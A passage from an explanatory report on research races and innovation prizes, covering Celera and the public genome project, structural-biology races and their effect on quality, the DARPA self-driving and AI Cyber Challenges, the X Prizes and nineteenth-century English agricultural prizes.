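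The public data did not reassemble under realistic conditions, so the long-range order in Celera's sequence must have come largely from its own paired reads. But the critics were right that the paper had not tested the approach on its own. Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of Celera's two assemblies was a pure application of it. One assembly used the public fragments to sort the data into about 3,800 regions before assembling each one.

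Istrail and colleagues, most of whom had worked at Celera, later reported a cleaner test. In December 2001 Celera had made a new assembly from its own reads and 104,000 pairs of public reads from the ends of long fragments. The assembly covered 92.7 percent of the nearly finished public sequence of 2003, with about 97 percent of that in the right order. This is good evidence that the approach could produce a high-quality draft with very little public data, but weaker evidence about the race, because Celera had improved its software since the 2001 paper.

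Researchers could also use the finished sequence to compare the drafts from the race. Each draft covered 86–88 percent of the genome, but they missed different parts, so together they covered 96.7 percent. Celera's two assemblies had 79–80 percent of their sequence in the right order, compared with 74 percent for the public draft, but the public draft covered repeats better. The two approaches had different weaknesses, much like uranium and plutonium in the Manhattan Project, and combining their data gave a better result than either alone. Most later genome projects used whole-genome shotgun sequencing or a mixture of the two approaches, according to *Improving Phrap-Based Assembly of the Rat Using “Reliable” Overlaps*.

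### How much sooner the sequence arrived

The public project finished about two years ahead of its original schedule, and many people credited the race. One of them had "no doubt" that the world was getting the genome much sooner than it would have without Venter, according to California Healthline's February 2001 press digest, *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*.

But the race saved two years only if the public project would otherwise have finished in 2005, as planned. Sequencing was becoming faster and cheaper anyway. New automated machines went on sale at about the time Celera started, and the public laboratories bought them too. Without a rival, they might have used those machines to finish early. They might also have finished late, as large projects often do, in which case the race saved more than two years.

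The race's effect on the draft is easier to believe, because the public project changed its plans within months of Celera's announcement. Researchers could start using a rough sequence in 2000, but producing it may have taken effort away from finishing the accurate one.

A historian could better estimate how much the race sped up sequencing with records of what each public laboratory expected to produce, and at what cost per base, just before Celera's announcement. Comparing those forecasts with actual output would show how much faster the work went, but not why, because the new machines, the extra money and the rivalry all arrived together. Data from laboratories that received the machines but little extra money would help separate these causes. The distinction matters to funders because a government could have paid for more machines without a race.

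### Genes that Celera sequenced first

A race may deliver a result sooner but leave it with a winner who restricts its use. Celera charged for access to its database, and companies needed a licence to use its data in products. Celera and the public project worked through the genome differently, so some genes appeared first in the public database and others first in Celera's. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted up to two years and ended once the public project had sequenced it too.

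*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010, final version 2013) used this difference to study the effects of the restrictions. It compared the two groups of genes by counting later publications that linked them to human traits and diseases, and the diagnostic tests that companies developed. Celera's restrictions reduced research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent, and the effect persisted after the genes became public. One possible explanation is that early studies of a gene make later ones easier, so a gene that gets less research in its first two years stays behind.

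A simple comparison could mislead if the public project had sequenced the most interesting genes first. Williams therefore also tracked how research on the genes changed when the restrictions ended. Several versions of the analysis gave similar results.

The study compares what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened had they always been public, so it does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Suppose Celera sequenced a gene in 2000 and the public project reached it in 2002. Without Celera, nobody would have had that sequence until 2002, or perhaps later if the public project had worked more slowly. The finding supports having a funder buy the winner's data and release it, as the French government did with Daguerre's patent, more than it supports preventing the race.

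By contrast, Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment. They measured both for gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications. Patented genes already looked more valuable before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would have made patents seem to encourage research. One of their methods therefore compared applications that went to lenient and strict examiners, as Ouellette (2015) notes in *Sampat & Williams on the Effect of Gene Patents on Follow-on Innovation*. This comparison isolates the effect of the patent if the choice of examiner is unrelated to the gene's value.

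The two findings are compatible, because Celera's restrictions were limits on access to the data itself, not patents. An inventor has to publish a patented invention, so other scientists can at least read about it, and many may ignore the patent while they do research. A sponsor worried about what happens after a race should probably care more about whether others can get the winner's data than about whether the winner has a patent.

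### The cost of coming second

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found more than a thousand races in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins. They grow a crystal of the protein, expose it to X-rays and fit a model to the resulting pattern. Before publication, journals require them to deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden, usually for two to six months. If two teams deposit models of the same protein before either becomes public, each has finished without seeing the other's work.

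Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. The losing paper was only 2.6 percent less likely to appear in a journal, but it received 21 percent fewer citations. Losing scientists received 20 percent fewer citations for their later work, or 34 percent fewer if they were new to the field. The winners were not consistently better or more famous than the losers, so most of these differences probably came from losing.

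The loser still received 44 percent of the pair's citations, whereas in Loury's model of patent races the winner takes the whole reward. The split also depended on reputation. A little-known laboratory that beat a famous one received only 46 percent of the citations, while a famous laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent.

Scientists thought losing was much worse than it was. In a survey of 822 of them, respondents expected a beaten paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winner. They also estimated a 27 percent chance that a rival would publish first after they had submitted a paper, while data from the archive suggest about 3 percent. If fear of losing makes scientists rush, telling them the real figures might help.

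### What racing did to speed and accuracy

The archive also records how good each model is. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) combines three measures of this into an index. None of the three depends on whether anyone finds the protein interesting. Resolution measures how much detail the X-ray data contain. R-free measures how well the model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it. The third measure counts parts of the protein bent at angles that rarely occur in nature.

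To measure competition, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They used this prediction as a measure of the structure's importance. Structures at the 90th percentile of importance were in a race about 10 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the more important structures faster and less accurately.

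Important proteins may be harder to work on, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern. Controlling for the proteins' size and complexity made little difference. Hill and Stein also ran a stronger test using publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups have less reason to race. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their work on important proteins should have suffered just as much, but it suffered less. The table shows this result and the results of two other tests.

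| Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and less important proteins, ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins, which attract more races, and proteins of other species | About 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
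| Survey of 309 structural biologists, told at random that a rival was likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4 percent lower score for planned checks |

If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of 0.4 standard deviations moves a typical structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. That can affect whether the structure is usable, because designing a drug to fit a protein requires a fairly detailed model. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of a common standard for resolution.

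The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. The archive records how long scientists took after collecting their X-ray data, but not how long they spent growing the crystal, which is often the slowest step. The structural-genomics groups also worked on smaller proteins and differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, results from the survey, which used randomly assigned scenarios, pointed in the same direction.

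### When others can repair rushed work

Publishing quickly need not be wasteful if others can build on the result. Hill and Stein give the example of an ornithologist who collected proteins from the eggs of over 700 bird species. If he had published early with half as many, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But anyone who wants to improve on a poor protein structure must usually grow new crystals and start again. If a careful team needs a year to produce a good model, and a rushed team publishes a poor one after six months, getting the good model then takes another year, for a total of 18 months of work instead of 12.

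Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. Any overspending from too many teams entering would be additional. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, including some that scientists may have repeated for other reasons, so the lower one seems safer.

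Sequencing the genome was more like the bird survey, because the public project could fill gaps in its draft without sequencing everything again. The rush to produce a draft in 2000 therefore probably did less lasting harm than rushing a protein structure does.

Structural biologists once had an informal rule that limited the damage races did to quality. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams left it to finish the work. Teams still competed to grow the crystals, which was the uncertain stage where extra attempts made success more likely, but the winner could then build its model of the protein carefully. The rule broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. A funder could impose a similar rule by paying several teams to reach an early milestone and only one to continue, if the remaining work is fairly predictable.

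### Fields where quality is harder to measure

According to Hill and Stein, racing lowers quality in another field only if three conditions hold. Scientists must agree on which problems are important, or they won't crowd into the same ones. They must also lose a lot by coming second. Finally, quality must depend on steady work, because a few more months make less difference if quality comes from a sudden insight.

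They put similar survey questions to scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 replies. In every field, scientists planned shorter schedules when a rival was likely, and in nearly every field they also planned less checking. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and the answers concern an imaginary project, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

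The finding that rivals make people work faster probably applies widely. The estimates of lost quality are harder to apply to other fields, because few have anything like the archive's scores. Those scores also let anyone check whether a structure is worth redoing. In a field without them, a rushed result may look as good as a careful one, and people may rely on it for years. Teams in a race also have the most reason to skip work that nobody will notice, which is one reason to worry about safety testing in races between AI developers. Hill and Stein's data can't show how large this effect is, because the archive records only measurable kinds of quality.

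Some mistakes can't be fixed without starting again, even after someone notices them. During the trials of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, some volunteers accidentally received half a dose, probably because of the extreme time pressure. Correcting the study would have meant recruiting new volunteers.

When nobody can score a result directly, a second team's result can serve as a check. Celera's paired reads revealed places where the public draft had pieces in the wrong order, and the public data contained repeats that Celera had missed. The check works only if the teams are independent and the losing team still publishes. In structural biology, about 85 percent of beaten projects were published, but only because the losing teams had already finished when they learned of their rivals. A team that hears earlier may stop, leaving no second result to compare with the first.

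## The DARPA Grand Challenge and other large technology prizes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military, held three contests for self-driving vehicles between 2004 and 2007. It set a course and a time limit in advance, so anyone could see which vehicles reached the end. Celera and the public genome project had not agreed on a test beforehand, which is partly why they argued for years about whose approach had worked.

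Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. But by 2002, more than a decade of military-funded research had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Congress had also given DARPA the power to award cash prizes, which the agency first used for the Grand Challenge.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

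DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours with no human help. It barred teams from using federal money because it hoped to attract people who didn't already work for the military. Nobody won, and DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes how each vehicle failed. The Red Team, from Carnegie Mellon University, went farthest, traveling 7.4 miles before it got stuck on a bank of earth. A rock the size of a football stopped another vehicle, and a third halted on a steep hill because it didn't apply enough throttle. TerraMax, a huge truck, kept backing away from bushes.

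DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race in October 2005. This time 195 teams applied. According to DARPA's report to Congress (2006), staff reduced them to 23 by watching videos of the vehicles, visiting 118 teams to run each vehicle around a 200-metre course, and holding eight days of trials at a racetrack. Results at each stage predicted fairly well how the vehicles did in the final. Klein's case for starting several designs and dropping the weaker ones depends on cheap early tests like these.

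Teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start, so they couldn't rehearse it. Stanford University's vehicle, Stanley, won, finishing about 11 minutes ahead of the Red Team's Sandstorm. Of the 23 vehicles, 22 went farther than any vehicle had in 2004.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | About 60 miles of streets, with traffic |
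| Time limit | 10 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles that started the final | 13 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 were within the limit | 6 |
| Best result | 7.4 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | Just over 4 hours |
| First prize | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million |

### How Stanley found the road

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically handle the course. Stanford therefore used a standard Volkswagen and concentrated on the software, which *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo et al., 2006) describes in detail.

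Five laser scanners on Stanley's roof measured the height of the ground ahead. The software divided the ground into a grid and marked a square as blocked if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. But the vehicle bounced as it drove, and an error of less than half a degree in its estimated tilt could make flat ground look like an obstacle. In its simplest form, this method wrongly marked 12.6 percent of drivable ground as blocked, and a single such mistake could send Stanley off the road.

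The team found that errors grew with the time between the two measurements, because the estimate of the vehicle's tilt drifted. The software therefore treated a height difference as less reliable if the measurements were further apart in time. To tune the software, someone drove the car over clear ground. The software labeled the ground the car drove over as drivable and strips on either side as blocked, then adjusted its settings to match these rough labels. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground wrongly marked as blocked fell to 0.002 percent. The share of off-road ground marked as blocked hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from marking less ground as blocked everywhere.

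Stanley's lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for 25 miles per hour, but the team thought, judging by the 2004 course, that it would need to reach 35. A camera could see farther, but the appearance of a road changes with the light, the dust and the surface. The software therefore learned the colours of a patch of ground that the lasers had just found clear, and looked for similar colours farther away, often as far as 70 metres. It could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second. Since drivable ground can also change colour, the software used the camera only to choose a speed. If the software couldn't find 40 metres of clear road, it slowed Stanley to 25 miles per hour.

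Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes without the camera, and might have lost to Sandstorm. Learned vision may have decided the winner, but a vehicle could finish without it. The Red Team, which entered Sandstorm and H1ghlander, relied more on planning. Its members spent the two hours before the start using maps and aerial images to adjust the path and speeds. H1ghlander had engine trouble during the race. The race was a good test of whether a vehicle could cross the desert, but an 11-minute margin with one run per vehicle is weak evidence about which approach was better.

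Stanford also left plenty of time for testing, with a complete vehicle running nearly a year before the race. In December 2004, a human driver had to take over about once a mile. By July 2005, it was once every 20 miles, and Stanley drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying trials without a human having to take over.

### Outside money and earlier research

The 2005 contest cost DARPA $9.8 million, and only $2 million of that was the prize. The rest paid for things such as site visits, the trials, tracking equipment and biological surveys of the desert.

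The teams paid for their vehicles with outside help. Stanford's team had about 50 people and support from Volkswagen, Intel, a venture-capital firm and others. Volkswagen's engineers led the work on the vehicle. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) guess that large inducement prizes typically attract private spending of two to ten times the purse, but did not check the figures behind that guess.

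DARPA's rules stopped teams from charging their costs to government contracts, but the teams still benefited from earlier grants. By 1988, a vehicle at Carnegie Mellon could follow lanes using a camera, according to the research review *Perception, Planning, Control, and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles*. Thrun and colleagues built on Carnegie Mellon's later work on finding roads in images. The prize produced results quickly in part because push funding had already trained researchers and given them methods to improve.

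### The Urban Challenge

In May 2006, DARPA announced a third contest, in which vehicles would have to drive through a mock city, obey traffic laws and deal with other cars (DARPA, 2006). This time it also offered some teams up to $1 million each in advance, in return for limited rights to use their technology. DARPA chose 11 teams for this funding, and another 78 applied to compete without it (Shuldiner, 2006, *DARPA Readies New Robot-Vehicle Challenge*).

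For a while the Urban Challenge had no cash prize, because Congress had let DARPA's power to award prizes lapse. *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked*, posted by Princeton's team, PAVE, before the application deadline, said the winners would get trophies instead. Many teams evidently wanted to compete anyway. Fewer than half as many applied as in 2005, but the task was also harder, so the drop doesn't show how much the money mattered. DARPA was eventually able to pay the top three teams $2 million, $1 million and $500,000, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

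The final took place in November 2007 at a former air force base in California, where professional drivers in 30 cars provided traffic. Teams received a map two days beforehand and their list of checkpoints five minutes before they started. Six vehicles finished, and the only collision between competitors happened at low speed.

Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, and Stanford's Junior came second. DARPA's archived page says Junior crossed the line a minute before Boss, but its current page says Boss finished 19 minutes before Junior. The vehicles started at different times, so Junior may have crossed first even though Boss was about 20 minutes faster, as Electronic Design reported. According to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007), the judges considered how well each vehicle drove as well as its speed, so a fast one that kept rolling through stop signs would probably have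 lost.

Five of the six finishers had received development money from DARPA. The exception was Little Ben, which a team led by the University of Pennsylvania built in under a year for less than $250,000. DARPA had funded teams that already looked promising, so their success doesn't show how much the money helped.

Team DAD never won a contest and traveled only 26 miles in 2005, but it had developed one of the most useful products of the contests, a rotating scanner with 64 lasers. Velodyne, a loudspeaker company run by members of the team, started selling the scanner for $75,000. Geo Week News' *DARPA Urban Challenge* reported that 7 of the 11 finalists used it in 2007.

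### From the contests to driverless taxis

Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. It hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Boss, and several people who had worked on Junior, including Dmitri Dolgov and Anthony Levandowski, who both helped write *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008). The project became the company Waymo in 2016, and Dolgov later became its co-chief executive. Jesse Levinson, also from Junior's team, co-founded Zoox. Dave Ferguson and Bryan Salesky both contributed to *Autonomous driving in urban environments* (2008), an account of Boss. Ferguson later co-founded Nuro, and Salesky co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022.

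Some of the methods lasted too. Thrun's *Toward Robotic Cars* describes how Junior compared laser readings of lane markings with a map, which in one example reduced its position error from about a metre to a few centimetres. Waymo also combines laser scanners with detailed maps. But the Urban Challenge had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and companies needed many more years of work and billions of dollars to deal with ordinary streets. Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020. The winning vehicles, like the radars in Klein's study, had passed their first full test early in their development.

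By spring 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Its cars had to handle road changes such as construction zones, which Thrun had listed among the problems that none of the DARPA contests addressed.

The military paid for the contests but got less from them. It missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin, though DARPA (2014) cited continuing work on unmanned vehicles for the Marine Corps by two companies that had taken part.

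### What would have happened without the contests

After the 2004 race, DARPA argued that the development of vehicles able to cross difficult terrain at a useful speed would probably have made little progress without the contest, unless somebody made a substantial new investment. That condition matters because a grant program could have been such an investment. DARPA also had a reason to defend its contest. Ten years later, it acknowledged that the effects of the contests weren't easy to quantify.

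The slow progress before 2002 and the improvement in only 19 months between the first two races support DARPA's argument. But computers, sensors and machine learning were getting better for other reasons, and DARPA was also paying researchers directly to work on learned off-road navigation in a separate program, Learning Applied to Ground Robots. Vehicles in 2005 would probably have been better than those in 2004 even without a prize.

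The contests probably had their largest effect by bringing together teams with practical experience of building whole vehicles and by showing Google whom to hire. If Google would otherwise have started its project a few years later, the contests may have brought driverless taxis forward by a similar amount, but we can't know when Google would have started without them. A grant program could well have backed Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, but it would have been much less likely to back a loudspeaker company. This is the best reason to think that the open contest achieved something grants would not have.

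### Prizes for private spaceflight

In 1996 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft able to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. In 2004 SpaceShipOne, designed by Burt Rutan's company, won the prize, which had been renamed the Ansari X Prize. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had spent more than $20 million on the craft, more than twice the prize money.

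The teams together spent over $100 million, according to Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*. Challenge Works, which runs prizes itself, counts this as a strength of prizes, because a sponsor's money attracts much more from others. In Loury's model, the same spending could be a sign of waste. The spending is a benefit only to the extent that the teams produced something useful and would not have spent the money as well elsewhere. Virgin Galactic licensed SpaceShipOne's technology but did not begin commercial flights until 2023, so the benefits were slow to appear.

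The Google Lunar X Prize offered more money, but no team won it. Google and the X Prize Foundation announced it in 2007, with $20 million for the first private team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. A second prize and bonuses made up another $10 million. The foundation extended the deadline several times and paid out about $6 million for intermediate achievements. In January 2018 it announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch in time.

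The Google Lunar X Prize purse was too small to finance a mission. SpaceIL, one of the finalists, eventually spent about $100 million on a lander that crashed in 2019. A successor to another finalist crashed landers in 2023 and 2025. In February 2024 Intuitive Machines, which had not competed for the prize, became the first private company to land a working craft on the Moon. NASA had given it a contract worth over $100 million to carry scientific instruments. The goal was achievable, but reaching it took six years beyond the contest's end and a customer willing to pay much more than the prize. Paul Allen had covered a similar funding shortfall in the Ansari contest, but most of the lunar teams had no such backer.

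### The Progressive Automotive X Prize

Researchers led by Fiona Murray of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the Progressive Automotive X Prize while it was running, interviewing teams and organisers, attending events and surveying participants. The prize offered $10 million for cars that could be produced commercially and could travel more than 100 miles on a gallon of petrol or its energy equivalent.

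*Using prizes to spur innovation* (MIT News, 2012) reports that 111 teams entered 136 vehicles. The teams included high-school students, families and start-up companies, and most of their money came from team members, friends and relatives. Together they spent far more than the prize money, and three teams each spent more than they could have won. Under the economic models of entry described earlier, those three teams would not have entered.

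Those models leave out entrants' other motives. Entrants told the researchers that they also wanted publicity, new markets and fun, and many didn't consider winning an important motive. Murray therefore doubts that it was necessarily inefficient for entrants to spend more than the purse. She also thinks duplication matters less when nobody knows what a good solution will look like. Her argument is reasonable for teams that enjoyed the work or gained customers, but it doesn't show that the spending by all 111 teams was worthwhile for society.

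*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) found that practice differed from theory in how hard it was to specify the goal, what motivated entrants and how much work it took to govern the contest. The organisers had planned one race for one class of vehicle, but they later split the contest into two divisions and added two more races.

Burstein and Murray (2016), in *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory*, argue from this case that a modern prize is more like experimental regulation, in which organisers manage uncertainty as they go, than a fixed payment for a fixed target. They may be right that some revision is unavoidable, but a sponsor who can change the rules halfway can also make it harder for a team to win, so teams need some protection. DARPA discussed draft rules with potential entrants before the 2005 contest, which allowed it to fix some problems in the rules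 before teams had spent much on meeting them.

Three cars shared the prize money in 2010, but none went into mass production. The organisers had required cars that could be manufactured, but as with the prize-winning refrigerator, this didn't ensure enough people would buy them.

### The Longitude Prize on antibiotic resistance

In 2014 Nesta launched the £8 million Longitude Prize, named after Britain's eighteenth-century reward for a way to find longitude at sea. The new prize was for a quick, cheap and accurate test that would help doctors decide when to prescribe antibiotics and which ones. Unnecessary use of antibiotics helps bacteria become resistant to them.

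Nesta initially hoped to have a winner within about five years, but it took ten. Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, won in June 2024 with a test for urinary infections that detects bacteria in about 15 minutes and within 45 minutes shows which antibiotic should work. The test grew out of research at Uppsala University. Sysmex, a large Japanese diagnostics company, had bought the business in 2022.

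Vehicles could attempt DARPA's course in a day, but a medical test has to work on samples from many patients before anyone can trust it, and a prize can do little to shorten that process. The £8 million prize was also small compared with the cost of developing and selling a diagnostic product, and many health systems have little reason to buy one when antibiotics are so cheap. The prize may have drawn attention to the problem and helped some small teams, to which Nesta also gave modest grants. But Astrego and its backers had commercial reasons to develop the test anyway.

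### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA continued to use prizes after 2007, with mixed results. According to its payment records, DARPA paid $3.5 million to the winners of a contest for disaster-response robots and $1.2 million to three companies that qualified for a contest to launch small rockets at short notice. The rocket contest ended in 2020 with its main prize unclaimed.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. Systems earned points for inputs that triggered a flaw and for patches that removed it without breaking the program. This gave DARPA an unusually good way to pick winners, because it knew where the planted flaws were and could check a patch by running the program.

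The contest paid out $29.5 million, most of it before the final.

| Stage | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Development funding, 2024 | $1 million to each of seven small businesses | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | $2 million to each of seven finalists | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three | $8.5 million |

Only 29 percent of the money depended on the final result. The rest let small companies afford to take part and gave all seven finalists a year of funding. AI companies also gave the teams credits for their language models. This was close to a parallel strategy in which DARPA paid for several approaches, tested them halfway and then rewarded the best.

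In the semifinal, the systems together found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent. In the final, they found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. The finalists then released their systems as open source, so other people could use the losing approaches as well as the winning one.

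The contest didn't cause all of the improvement between the two rounds. The language models the systems used improved greatly during that year, and AI companies were developing those models for many other customers. The planted flaws also differed between the rounds. DARPA could have separated some of these effects by running the 2024 systems on the 2025 flaws, first with the old language models and then with the new ones.

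### Judging a prize by watching the contest

A contest can show that something is possible, as DARPA's did in 2005 when five vehicles crossed the desert. Observers can see this without knowing what would have happened if there had been no prize. They can also find out who entered, how much the teams spent and whether early rounds predicted later ones. A sponsor can use these facts to plan another contest, even without knowing how much the last one achieved.

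A prize's effect is hard to measure. The improvement from 7 miles to 132 in the DARPA Grand Challenge reflects the money, the publicity, the deadline, a second attempt and a year and a half of technological progress. Kudymowa and colleagues warn that historical case studies of prizes are often misleading.

Whether a prize counts as a success can also depend on when the sponsor stops. If DARPA had given up in March 2004, the Grand Challenge might now be an example of a prize with too difficult a goal. Firefly Aerospace's successful landing in March 2025 might have put a private company much closer to winning the Lunar X Prize if it had still been open, although NASA paid for that mission too.

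Better records would make a prize's effect easier to measure. Before announcing a prize, a sponsor could ask research groups what they already planned to do and how much they expected to spend, then follow both the groups that entered and those that didn't. The entrants would still differ from the rest, perhaps because they were already closer to a solution. A sponsor with several equally suitable problems could also choose at random which ones get a prize, then compare progress on all of them.

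## Statistical studies and experiments on prizes

In 1855 the Royal Agricultural Society of England began offering prizes for different kinds of machine in a fixed three-year rotation, because inventors were entering more machines in its competitions than its engineers could test. This made the choice of which problems got a prize close to random.

### English agricultural prizes, 1839–1939

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2011), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied the Society's 98 shows between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements in its competitions and won 1,986 cash prizes and medals. The Society announced its main prizes a year in advance, and its engineers tested the entries in realistic conditions. For example, they ran reaping machines on working farms at harvest time and measured the force needed to pull each plough.

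The judges withheld a prize if no entry was good enough. In 1877 the Society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind cut corn into sheaves, but no entry worked well enough to win. The American inventor Cyrus McCormick, who had entered that year, won the medal in 1878 with an improved machine.

Brunt and colleagues also assembled a list of over 900,000 British patents and picked out those for farm machinery and related equipment. They tested whether a category of machine attracted more entries and patents in years when the Society offered more cash or medals for it. They controlled for nationwide changes from year to year and for each category's long-term trend.

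| Outcome | Doubling the cash on offer | One more medal of any kind | One more gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries, 1839–1939 | +7% | +12% | +53%* |
| Entries during the rotation, 1856–1872 | +12% | No clear effect | +144%* |
| Patents, 1839–1939 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Patents during the rotation | Under +1%* | +8%* | +12% to +16% |
| Renewed patents during the rotation | No clear effect | +18%* | +23%* |

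*Not statistically significant in at least one version of the analysis that includes both cash and medals.

The effect on entries is the clearest result, but a manufacturer might enter a machine it would have built anyway. Patents are better evidence of new inventions, and neither cash nor medals had a detectable effect on patents over the whole century.

The results for patents are different in the years when the Society rotated its prizes among categories. It offered prizes for tillage and drainage one year, for growing and harvesting crops the next, and for preparing crops and animal feed in the third. It had fixed this order in 1855, so it couldn't move prizes to whichever category was advancing fastest. In these years, a gold medal raised the number of patents in its category by 12 to 16 percent, while doubling the cash prize raised it by less than 1 percent.

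The effect appears only in this period, which is odd because if the Society usually favoured fields that were already advancing, the estimate for the whole century should be too high, not too low. Brunt and colleagues suggest that the rotation gave inventors more time to prepare. Or the Society may usually have favoured fields that were behind. For example, it offered six of its 16 gold medals for harvesting machinery because British machines were much worse than American ones.

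The rotation was also not quite a random experiment, because it determined which category had prizes each year, but the Society still decided which machines in that category deserved a gold medal. At most 11 of the 16 gold medals were awarded during the rotation period, so the estimate depends on very few cases.

### Patent quality and diverted effort

Many patents are worth little, so Brunt and colleagues also counted only those whose owners paid the £50 required by the end of the third year to keep them. Owners paid for between 26 and 33 percent of patents, presumably those they expected to earn more than the fee. Gold medals appear to have increased these more valuable patents by 23 percent, but the result is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes cash prizes. The measure also misses good inventions whose owners couldn't afford the fee.

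A prize for ploughs might only draw inventors away from improving threshing machines. To test this, Brunt and colleagues followed inventors who entered or patented more than once during the rotation. Of 454 repeat entrants, 95 moved to a different category, as did 300 of 573 repeat patentees. Neither group was significantly more likely to move to a category when it offered prizes.

The best estimate is that a gold medal raised an entrant's odds of moving by at least 50 percent, but so few people moved that the true effect could easily be zero or much larger. Among patentees, the odds were slightly lower when there was a gold medal. The data therefore don't show a consistent shift, but they can't rule out a moderate one.

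Gold medals were also followed by 17 to 20 percent more patents from inventors who never entered the competitions. Brunt and colleagues think these inventors learned from the list of prizes which problems were worth solving. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the Society offered gold medals in fields where patents were about to increase for other reasons.

Inventors may also have changed when they patented rather than how much they invented. The rotation made the year of the plough prizes easy to predict, so someone with a new plough could wait until then to patent it. Inventors about to show a machine to their rivals also had more reason to patent it. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But they probably missed some of the prizes' benefits, because they counted only patents from the year of the show and inventors patented only about 18 percent of the entries.

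### Why medals may have worked better than cash

On average, the Society's cash prizes were worth about a third of the price of one winning machine, and in 1848 manufacturers unanimously told the Society that even winning didn't cover their costs. A medal could be worth much more because it helped to sell every machine of that type. If a manufacturer made £5 on each sale, a medal that attracted 100 more customers was worth 50 times as much as a £10 prize.

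Even the cash prizes seem to have worked partly as advertising. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same raised entries by 23 percent, but making each prize larger didn't attract more entries. Few of these prizes were large enough to pay for much development, so the result doesn't show how inventors would respond to a prize worth millions.

Medals cost little to make, but people valued them because they trusted the Society's tests. Those tests cost an estimated £2,000 a year in 1878, whereas the Society's cash prizes averaged only about £150 a year over the century. This expense was a major reason the Society later held fewer competitions. A sponsor that replaces cash with medals may therefore save less than it expects, especially if it doesn't already have a good reputation and a convincing selection test.

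Boudreau, Menietti and Lakhani, in *Payoffs in Contests*, found that modern competitors also placed substantial value on taking part, beyond the prizes. This extra value fell sharply when a contest offered both a lot of cash and a good chance to show skill. Adding a large cash prize to a prestigious award may therefore achieve less than the two would separately.

### Poorly designed prizes in Britain, France and the United States

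The economic historian Zorina Khan is much more sceptical of prizes. Her *Prestige and Profit* (2017) studies several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts, a separate institution founded in London in 1754. By 1782 it had proposed 5,932 prizes and paid about a third of them. In 1763 it offered more than £18,000 in cash prizes on an annual income of around £4,000, so it probably expected most to go unclaimed.

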